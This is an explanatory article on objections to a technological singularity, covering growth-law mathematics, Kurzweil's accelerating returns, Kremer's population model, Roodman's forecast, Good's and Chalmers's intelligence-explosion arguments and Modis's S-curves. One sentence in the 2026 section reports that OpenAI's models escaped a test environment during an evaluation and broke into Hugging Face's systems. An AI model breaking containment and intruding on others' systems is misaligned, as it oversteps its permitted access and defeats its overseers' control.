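# Objections to the technological singularity from growth curves, complex systems and self-improving models

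## What a singularity is, and what the objections deny

A technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway acceleration of technology or machine intelligence, fast enough to end human affairs as we know them. The word goes back to 1958, when the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that this might come about if a machine were good enough at designing machines to build a better one, which would build a better one still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, spread the term in a 1993 essay. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave dates for it, predicting that machines would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that humans would merge with computers around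 2045.

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and finds that most of the discussion falls into three groups. In one group, which includes Kurzweil, a singularity is accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Good's singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which machine capability grows rapidly because AI systems design better AI systems. Vinge's is a limit to prediction, a point past which people cannot foresee events because something more intelligent than people is shaping what happens.

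Many writers mix these meanings, but the meanings can conflict. Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of AI risk who sorted the field into much the same three schools, states the strong form of accelerating change as the claim that technology follows smooth and therefore predictable curves. That claim is hard to reconcile with the belief that the future becomes unpredictable after a certain date. A takeover by machine intelligence also does not require acceleration. Sandberg gives the example of a machine intelligence that improves at a constant rate. Observers barely notice its progress while it is far below the human level, where it starts, but it crosses the narrow human range quickly and keeps improving at the same rate.

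"Singularity" also has a strict, mathematical sense: a point in finite time at which a quantity in a growth model goes to infinity. More loosely, it means a period of technological change so fast that people can no longer follow, predict or control it. Very few people defend the strict sense as a literal forecast. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings and adds that few, if any, find it plausible. He complains that the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it must involve an infinity. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues that the metaphor came from black holes. An outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, and by analogy nobody today can see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

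### The dispute of 2026

In the summer of 2026, public uses of the word "singularity" diverged in meaning. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," in an episode of the *Relentless* podcast released on 25 July. Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on X three days earlier. Both remarks came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI.

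News reports disagreed about what Altman had claimed. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took the threshold to be the point at which AI surpasses humans. Altman's description fits neither reading very well. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described accelerating change, saying that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point.

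If accelerating change is the test, Altman has a decent case. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* cites the non-profit METR, which measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete at least half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. That length rose from about four minutes for a March 2024 model to roughly twelve hours by early 2026.

The case for an intelligence explosion is much weaker. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the threshold had not been met. He doubted that Altman believed otherwise, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that humans at the AI companies still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, though AI had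 begun to take over parts of this work. Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, where he described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from a system rewriting its own code with complete autonomy.

People may not be able to tell when they have reached the limit to prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus considered several definitions, including loss of control, merging with machines, the end of foresight and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and concluded that the world had reached none of them. He also complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had said what they meant by the term.

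The word's meaning is still unsettled. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here". According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, he meant AI that speeds up scientific research, which in turn yields better AI. Altman and Russell could agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. If Altman's exponential curve is the right description, there is no singularity in the strict sense, because an exponential never reaches infinity.

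### The growth law

A short equation shows why. Let A be the level of some quantity, such as world population, economic output or a measure of AI capability, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it grows. The simplest family of growth laws makes that speed depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace of growth, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current level of A feeds back into further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1). How growth proceeds depends on whether p is below, equal to or above 1.

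If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, but A keeps growing, as a power of time. If p equals 1, the percentage rate is constant and growth is exponential, so A doubles at equal intervals and remains finite at every date. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, and from a starting level A₀, A reaches infinity after a finite time of 1/[k(p−1)A₀^(p−1)].

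If p = 2, k = 0.1 and the starting level is 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). A is 2 at time 5, 10 at time 9, 100 at time 9.9 and infinite at time 10. The first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on. These times add up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 units of time.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, behaves quite differently. It starts out nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its equation multiplies the exponential law by a brake that tightens as A nears the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, for instance, dA/dt = 0.1A(1 − A/100). Here are the curves side by side, all starting at 1 with k = 0.1:

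| Time | p = 1/2 | Exponential (p = 1) | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.67 | infinite |
| 46 | 10.9 | 99.5 | 50.1 | no value |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | 99.6 | no value |

The exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 2 per cent up to time 10, but by time 100 the exponential is more than 200 times the logistic. The hyperbolic curve does not look very alarming at time 5, halfway to its singularity.

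Hyperbolic growth is one kind of super-exponential growth, meaning growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Other kinds, such as e^(t²), are finite at every date and so have no singularity. A rising percentage growth rate therefore does not by itself show that a singularity lies ahead. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that people have neglected super-exponential growth without a singularity, and that a strict singularity is harder to get than recent economic models suggest.

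The law also assumes that a single number can measure what is growing. That is reasonable for population but open to doubt for intelligence. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, say there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Even where a number exists, p depends on which number is used. If computing power per dollar grows exponentially, the number of times it has doubled grows linearly, so a forecaster who plots doublings sees no acceleration.

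### Two ways to argue from a growth curve

Forecasters may believe that a law of this kind will hold in the future for two different reasons. They may use an inductive model, which means fitting the law to past data and extending the curve without stating what produces the growth. Or they may use a generative model of progress, which means starting from a mechanism, such as a feedback loop, and working out what growth it would produce. This use of "generative" is unrelated to generative AI.

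Michael Kremer's model of world population, which Sandberg sets out, is generative. It assumes that people live at subsistence level, so better technology supports more people rather than making each person richer. It also assumes that technology improves at a rate proportional to the population multiplied by the existing level of technology, since a larger population contains more inventors and inventors build on earlier inventions. Together, these assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, which is the growth law with p = 2. The model would be inductive if a demographer had instead reached the same equation by fitting a curve to historical population figures.

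The two models would give the same date for the singularity, but they can fail in different ways. The demographer's curve fails if whatever drove past growth stops, and nobody could see that coming from the curve alone. Kremer's model rests on a subsistence assumption that people can check. If people begin to have fewer children as they get richer, the assumption breaks and the forecast no longer holds. However, a mechanism can be coherent and still leave out a bottleneck or rely on a feedback that is weaker in reality than on paper. Good's argument about machines that design machines is generative. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns combines both approaches, since he extends measured trends and also proposes a feedback to explain them.

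An objection may therefore apply to only one kind of model. The observation that most growth curves flatten is a problem for someone who merely extends a curve, but someone who relies on a mechanism can reply that the loop in question has never run before. The claim that an AI model trained on its own output does not improve is an objection to the loop, not to a fitted trend.

### Three things that "cannot" may mean

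Critics often say that there "cannot" be a singularity. This may mean that a singularity cannot happen, that it could happen but nobody can infer it from these models, or that it could begin but would end early. (Much of the dispute of 2026 concerned something weaker than any of these. Marcus, for one, says that the singularity has not arrived and probably will not this decade, and allows that superintelligence may come someday.)

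The claim that a singularity cannot happen is easy to defend in the strict sense. Sandberg points out that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any growth that depends on resources must eventually slow to match. Physics also limits a system of one kilogram and one metre to on the order of 10^43 bits of information. These limits exclude infinity but, as he says, they are very wide, so they leave room for enormous growth. Some growth theorists have nevertheless ruled out every value of p above 1, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model can describe the present and the near future accurately even though it breaks down close to its singular date.

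The worked example supports him. Adding a factor to the hyperbolic law so that growth stops at 1,000 gives dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1000). This removes the strict singularity, because A never becomes infinite. But A still passes 10 at about time 9.02, 100 at about 9.95 and 900 at about 10.08. The loose singularity remains, because A takes five time units to double for the first time but later rises ninefold in little more than a tenth of a unit.

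The objection that "it would end early" is therefore stronger the lower the ceiling is. If the ceiling stood at 3, the same brake would prevent anything dramatic. A critic who shows that all growth saturates has shown only that there is some ceiling. To deny a singularity in the loose sense, the critic also needs evidence about the particular technology, showing that growth would reach the ceiling before people could no longer follow events.

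The claim that nobody can infer a singularity is about the quality of the forecast. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gives an example in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. From any point on an exponential curve, he says, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. The feeling of standing at a critical moment is therefore no evidence of one, because people would have had it at every earlier date too. This is a sound objection to anyone who argues from that feeling. It does not make a singularity any less likely, and a forecaster with a tested mechanism could accept it without changing the forecast.

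The objections can conflict with each other. A critic who holds that past curves cannot be used to predict future growth cannot consistently fit a logistic curve to the same data to predict a ceiling, since that is also an inference from past curves. Expecting a takeoff to start and then stall also means accepting that the feedback loop works for a while.

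## The case for a singularity: accelerating history and machines that improve machines

People who expect a singularity often argue from history. Population, economic output and computing power have all had long periods in which their percentage growth rate rose, and if the causes persist, growth should keep speeding up. Kurzweil made the best-known argument of this kind, and economists have made more careful ones. Good's argument about machines that design machines does not depend on a historical trend.

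### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The main evidence is the falling price of computation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) compared how many instructions per second $1,000 in constant dollars bought on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and they curved upward. He estimated that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

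Many people know the later part of this trend as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who noted in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 24 months. Kurzweil counted chips as the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve and that another takes over when it approaches its ceiling, so the joined S-curves make a single curve that keeps rising.

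Kurzweil agrees with his critics that every individual technology levels off. He predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and expected three-dimensional circuits to succeed it. But a chain of S-curves does not by itself produce a rising growth rate. If each technology raises computing power a thousandfold over twenty years before it flattens, the combined curve is an ordinary exponential. The growth rate rises only if later technologies improve faster than earlier ones.

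Kurzweil gives two reasons why they should. Better computers help engineers design the next computers, and cheaper computing attracts more investment. He turned both into equations. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dV/dt proportional to V, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially on its own, so that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to N times V. Now the percentage growth rate of V rises along with N, and V grows as a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil prints as his solution actually grows like e^(t²), which is slower. But his equations do lead to a double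 exponential, and so does the curve he fits to the data.)

On that fitted curve, the doubling time is about four years in 1900, a little over a year in 2000 and about eight months in 2050. Kurzweil used the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049. He put one brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The curve is so steep that a figure ten times higher would delay the first date by only about three years.

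Kurzweil thinks the same law applies to technology in general and to biological evolution before it. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, while the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions. By the year 1000, a fundamental change in technology took only a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This evidence is much weaker than the computing data, because deciding which changes are fundamental takes more judgment than measuring instructions per second. Theodore Modis reads such milestones as part of an S-curve.

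The obvious objection is that growth runs out of resources. Kurzweil gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. He replies that technological evolution draws on the tools each stage passes to the next and on the variety of human ideas and market conditions, both of which he considers relatively unbounded. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but he expects, based on his models, that civilisation will not come near those limits this century.

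None of this gives a singularity in the strict sense, and Kurzweil writes that the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". But that conclusion depends on his equation, which assumes that each addition to knowledge adds a fixed amount to computing power. He called this assumption conservative, because in practice innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that they multiply, so that computing power V grows exponentially with knowledge W (V = e^W). If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V², which is the growth law with p = 2 and has a strict singularity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, admitted that he had been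 surprised that setting the exponent to 2 was enough to produce one.

So if Kurzweil had put his own view of how innovations combine into his model, he would have derived the infinity he doubts. In the appendix to his 2005 book, as *singularity as phase transition* (2011) points out, he derives formulas for hyperbolic growth and then dismisses them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred a law in which dA/dt is proportional to A log A, which gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. He comes closest to a strict singularity in the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, where he speculates that a civilisation able to create new universes could exceed any finite level of intelligence, and compares this to a mathematical singularity. The comparison is loose, because a plain exponential also exceeds every finite level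 if it runs for long enough.

### More people, more ideas

Kurzweil's computing data cover one century and one product. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used estimates of world population going back a million years and derived the law of growth before looking at the data.

In his model, output from a fixed amount of land is AN^α, where N is population, A is the level of technology and α is a number between 0 and 1. Output per person is therefore AN^(α−1), which falls as the land gets more crowded.

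The second step is the subsistence assumption, which holds AN^(α−1) constant. Population must then grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

The third step is the assumption that more people produce more inventions. It relies on the fact that an idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and each invention improves technology by some percentage, the growth rate of technology is gN, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the steps together gives:

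dN/dt = [g/(1−α)]N²

This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

Kremer tested this by regressing the growth rate of world population on its level, using 37 dates from one million BC to 1990. If technology improved independently of population, the slope would be zero and the intercept positive. He found a slope of 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and an intercept very close to zero. In other words, each extra billion people went with growth about half a percentage point faster. Here is how that line compares with some of his data:

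| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth to the next date in his data | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The fit is impressive up to 1900 and fails by 1980. The slope also depends on the choice of dates, and was 1.11 when Kremer used only 11 evenly spaced ones. Starting from the population of 1950, the first regression reaches infinity after about 76 years and the second after about 37. The data therefore support faster-than-exponential growth much better than any particular date for reaching infinity.

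Ancient population figures are uncertain, but Kremer argues that random errors should bias the data against his model. If historians underestimate the population at one date, they will overestimate the growth that follows, so small populations will appear to grow quickly.

However, a good fit does not show that people caused the growth. Kremer points out that the same curve would appear if population had no effect on technology and technology drove its own growth, with dA/dt proportional to about the fourth power of A. He rules this out with modern data. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, which under that law should have made its growth rate eight times higher, but nothing like that happened. He also finds that among societies that had no technological contact with each other, those with more land, and hence more people at the start, had faster technological change. This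 is better evidence for the mechanism than the world totals are, because fitting a curve to those totals would give no reason to expect it.

World output accelerated even more sharply than population. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that output grew roughly as the square of population between the years 1 and 1973. There were more people, and each produced a larger surplus above subsistence.

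The acceleration then stopped, with world population growth peaking at about 2.1 per cent a year around 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Kremer's fuller model accounts for this. Because population growth has a maximum speed, accelerating technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, and income per person starts to rise. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children, and extra output no longer produces extra inventors. Another growth model, in Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), matches thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise in less than two centuries.

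Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the same theory explains why growth accelerated over 10,000 years and why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. In the past, higher output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas. Then birth rates fell, and higher output no longer led to more people. The recent steady growth is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it looks, because growth could accelerate again if higher output led to more inventors in some new way.

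### Roodman's forecast

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used the inductive argument to estimate a date for the singularity. He fitted a growth model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to the present. The model includes random shocks, so it gives probabilities for a range of possible futures. In the model, output has an even chance of becoming infinite before 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a less extreme figure from the same model, a 50 per cent probability that annual growth reaches at least 30 per cent by 2043. At that rate the world economy would double in under three years.

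In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman uses a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky between an inside view, based on the details of the case, and an outside view, based on how often similar things have happened before. He considers it reasonable, on an inside view, to expect world growth to settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as populations stop growing and more countries catch up with the technological frontier. He uses the fitted model as an outside view to test that expectation, not as his own prediction.

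He also doubts that the trajectory must be upward. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* he writes that the future could bring an implosion, in which humanity crosses environmental thresholds or the creative process behind growth "runs amok, as in an AI dystopia". He thinks a mixture of growth and collapse is more likely than either alone, and he concludes that the range of possible futures is wide. That conclusion is modest for a model that reaches infinity in the 2040s, and it seems about right. The fit shows that steady growth is recent, but it cannot show whether anything will replace the feedback that falling birth rates broke.

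### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's proposal of 1965 amounts to a replacement, though he was not thinking about demography. If machines can invent, the number of inventors no longer depends on how many children people have. His argument can be set out like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which means a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
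2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than people can, and so a better one than itself.
4. Its successor would be a better designer again, and could repeat the step.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be, as Sandberg quotes him, "the last invention that man need ever make".

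The third step is clever. If the first machine was the best that people could build, a designer better than people should be able to improve on it. The fourth step is weaker. Good leaves it implicit, as Ord notes, and even if it is true, it does not guarantee an explosion. If the first successor is better by one unit, the next by half a unit, the next by a quarter and so on, every machine improves on the last but the total gain never exceeds two units.

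The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 with weaker assumptions. He used "AI" for machine intelligence at the human level, "AI+" for intelligence greater than any human's, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which exceeds the best human minds by a very wide margin. His premises were:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

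It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise, to allow for a disaster or a decision not to build such machines.

Chalmers starts from human-level machines, whereas Good starts from a machine that already far surpasses people. Chalmers also suggests, as Good's fourth step does not, that increases in intelligence may bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the gains do not dwindle, and the argument needs only enough rounds of improvement to reach superintelligence, without any claim about infinity.

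Neither argument includes the quantities needed to determine whether the gains stay proportionate. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows how one might quantify them. Let A be the level of AI, I the fixed intelligence of the human engineers who build it, and k a constant. At first dA/dt = kIA, so AI improves exponentially. When A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering and A replaces I in the equation. This gives dA/dt = kA², and A goes to infinity in finite time.

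Kendiukhov illustrates this by assuming that processor speeds double every 18 months and that the human brain is a hundred times faster than current machines. AI then matches its engineers in about ten years, and the singularity arrives about two years after that. If the brain were instead a thousand times faster than current machines, the singularity would come only five years later. He presents these numbers as an illustration, and they are only that, because processor speed is a crude measure of engineering ability.

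His more important result is that forecasters cannot tell from the trend in the years when people did the engineering whether a singularity will follow. If the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, AI grows doubly exponentially after the takeover, and there is no singularity. Before the takeover, both versions give exactly the same exponential, because the engineers' intelligence is constant in both. The evidence would have to come from the changeover itself, when AI does part of the work, and Kendiukhov suggests watching for an upward bend in the trend at that point.

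### When AI supplies the research labour

Recent models begin with a theory of ordinary human research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. His central equation, in the notation that Ord uses, is:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ measures the gain from more labour. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each advance uses up some of the easier discoveries, so the next percentage improvement takes more work.

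With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than exponentially. Its exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Steady growth requires a growing research workforce. If L grows at n per cent a year, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/β per cent. Jones proposed this model to explain why growth had not sped up as the number of researchers rose. It allows continued progress but weighs strongly against a singularity.

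AI changes what L is. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work an AI system gets out of each unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research. Suppose also that AI can do the research as well as people can. Then the labour supply is:

L = CA

If efficiency doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

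dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C is held constant, this is the growth law dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β, because p is then above 1. This is equivalent to the returns ratio, r = λ/β, being above 1, in which case AI labour alone can sustain acceleration.

To see why, follow a single doubling of efficiency. It doubles the research labour, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. It also makes the next percentage improvement harder, by a factor of 2^β. If λ is larger, the next doubling takes less time than the last one did. If β is larger, it takes more. The following values are made up for illustration, with a first doubling that takes one year in every case:

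| λ | β | Returns ratio r | Growth exponent p | Second doubling | Ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.81 years | 4.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 1.23 years | 30 years | never |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient. In this example, β alone determines whether that takes five years or thirty, and researchers disagree about the real values of both exponents.

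Even with a returns ratio below 1, the feedback speeds up progress, provided computing power keeps growing. In the last row's case, if human researchers did the work and their number grew by 10 per cent a year, efficiency would grow by about 7 per cent a year. If AI did the work and computing power grew by 10 per cent a year, efficiency growth would settle at 20 per cent a year, because each improvement would also add to the labour force. This growth is much faster but still exponential, and whether it counts as a singularity in the loose sense is debatable.

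The derivation makes some large assumptions. It counts only AI labour, although the model can be extended to a mix of people and AI in which the AI share rises over time. It also measures efficiency but not intelligence. Ord observes that a model in which the same kind of researcher gets cheaper describes a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably choose the best combination of efficiency and intelligence improvements. This argument is reasonable as long as AI can do all of the research.

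### How the argument could fail

Most proponents expect hyperbolic growth models to fail before they reach infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes otherwise, and Kendiukhov says that AI cannot reach an infinite level. Proponents claim that hyperbolic growth will describe events better than exponential growth for some period before then.

A critic therefore has to show that the model fails early, and different objections apply to different parts of it. The objection that growth curves level off applies most directly to Kurzweil. He accepts that each technology levels off, so the critic has to deny that a successor will always be ready in time. Applied to the AI-labour model, the objection is that A has a low ceiling.

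Critics who study complex systems can question the model's assumptions that λ, β and δ stay constant throughout the period of growth and that nothing outside the feedback limits that growth. If coordination gets harder as the system grows, or if research has to wait for experiments and electricity, values measured today will be too optimistic for later periods.

A more radical objection is that nobody can model new possibilities in advance. Each of these equations assumes that the same quantity keeps growing by the same rule. If progress consists mostly of things nobody could have listed beforehand, the problem is representing it with A at all, and better estimates of the exponents will not help.

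The claim that a model trained on its own output does not improve is an objection to Good's fourth step and Chalmers's third premise. A thousand copies of an AI system add nothing to L if their output cannot be used to build a better system. The feedback would then stop even if λ were well above β.

The remaining doubts are about how strong and how fast the feedback is, assuming it works. If AI research gets harder faster than AI labour grows, β exceeds λ and there is no runaway. Each cycle of improvement also takes time, which an equation with continuous growth leaves out. In a 1985 model, Ray Solomonoff had each doubling of computing speed take half as long as the last, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Engineers would eventually have to design, build and test a new generation of computers in less than a second.

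## The objection that growth curves level off

Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded the forecasting consultancy Growth Dynamics, has argued for more than twenty years that no singularity is coming. Kurzweil, who expects one, used Modis's data on historical milestones. Modis (2012) states the objection in a heading of *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*: "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves."

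An epidemic spreads faster as more people carry the disease, until few people are left to infect. Modis thinks all growth in nature and society follows this pattern, so that any growth that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve and must eventually level off.

### How much growth is left

The logistic curve has a convenient property that shows how far it still has to rise. Let M be the ceiling, t₀ the date at which the curve reaches half of it, and k the early growth rate:

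A = M/(1 + e^(−k(t−t₀)))

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential E = Me^(k(t−t₀)). Now let s be the share of the ceiling already reached, A/M. Rearranging the logistic formula gives e^(k(t−t₀)) = s/(1−s), so E = A/(1−s), or:

A = E(1 − s)

The logistic therefore falls below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. When it is 10 per cent below the exponential, it is at 10 per cent of the ceiling and can still grow tenfold. Modis measures the gap as a percentage of the logistic's own level, which gives slightly larger figures. He thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 per cent, which appears when the logistic is at 13 per cent of the ceiling and can still grow a little over sevenfold.

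This works once people can see the curve bend. Before then, they know only that s is small, so the remaining rise is at least sevenfold and could be a millionfold. To set an upper limit on that rise, Modis argues separately in *There Will Be No Singularity* that a process below 10 per cent of its final size cannot have a very serious impact on society, just as a tree seedling below a tenth of its full height is still vulnerable to rabbits. Any trend that already looks explosive would then have only a 7- to 10-fold rise left.

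The argument depends mostly on the seedling rule, which Modis's own examples contradict. He estimated in 2012 that transistor counts were at about 12.5 per cent of their ceiling. They had been doubling every two years, so in 1992 they were at about 0.01 per cent, yet computers were already having a serious impact.

World population is an even clearer case, because he fits a logistic curve to it twice. The fit to data since 1900 levels off below 10 billion. The fit to data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. The six billion people alive in 2000 were about a third of 1 per cent of that higher ceiling. The two ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which shows how hard it is to estimate the top of an S-curve from its early part.

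### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis's other argument draws on the whole of history. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gathered 302 dates from 13 lists of major events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and one by Paul Boyer, a Nobel-winning biochemist. He sorted the dates into time buckets that get longer further into the past, and took the peak of each cluster as a single "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates together to 1995.

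He then needed a number for each one. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that the biggest milestones are all about equally important, and so the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by the gap that follows it. Here is the calculation for the latest milestones, using the dates in Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*:

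| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.010 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2023 | unknown | unknown |

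Finally, he plotted complexity against the milestone's number in the sequence and fitted two curves. The first was a bell curve, which shows how the rate of logistic growth rises and falls. In the 2002 study it peaked around 1990, with milestones about 38 years apart, and the gaps lengthen after that. The second was an exponential, on which each gap is a little under half the one before.

Modis calls that second curve exponential because complexity rises by a fixed percentage with each milestone, but plotted against time the curve is hyperbolic. Milestones arrive at a rate proportional to C, the complexity each one adds, so the yearly percentage growth of C is also proportional to C. This is the growth law with p = 2, and on Modis's figures its singularity falls around 2022.

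He preferred the logistic curve, which fitted at a 70 per cent confidence level against 30 per cent for the exponential. These figures measure how well each curve matches the data, not the odds that it is true. He also thought the exponential defied common sense, because it would soon have put world-changing events days apart. By 2012 he called the better fit a weak argument and put more weight on the forecasts.

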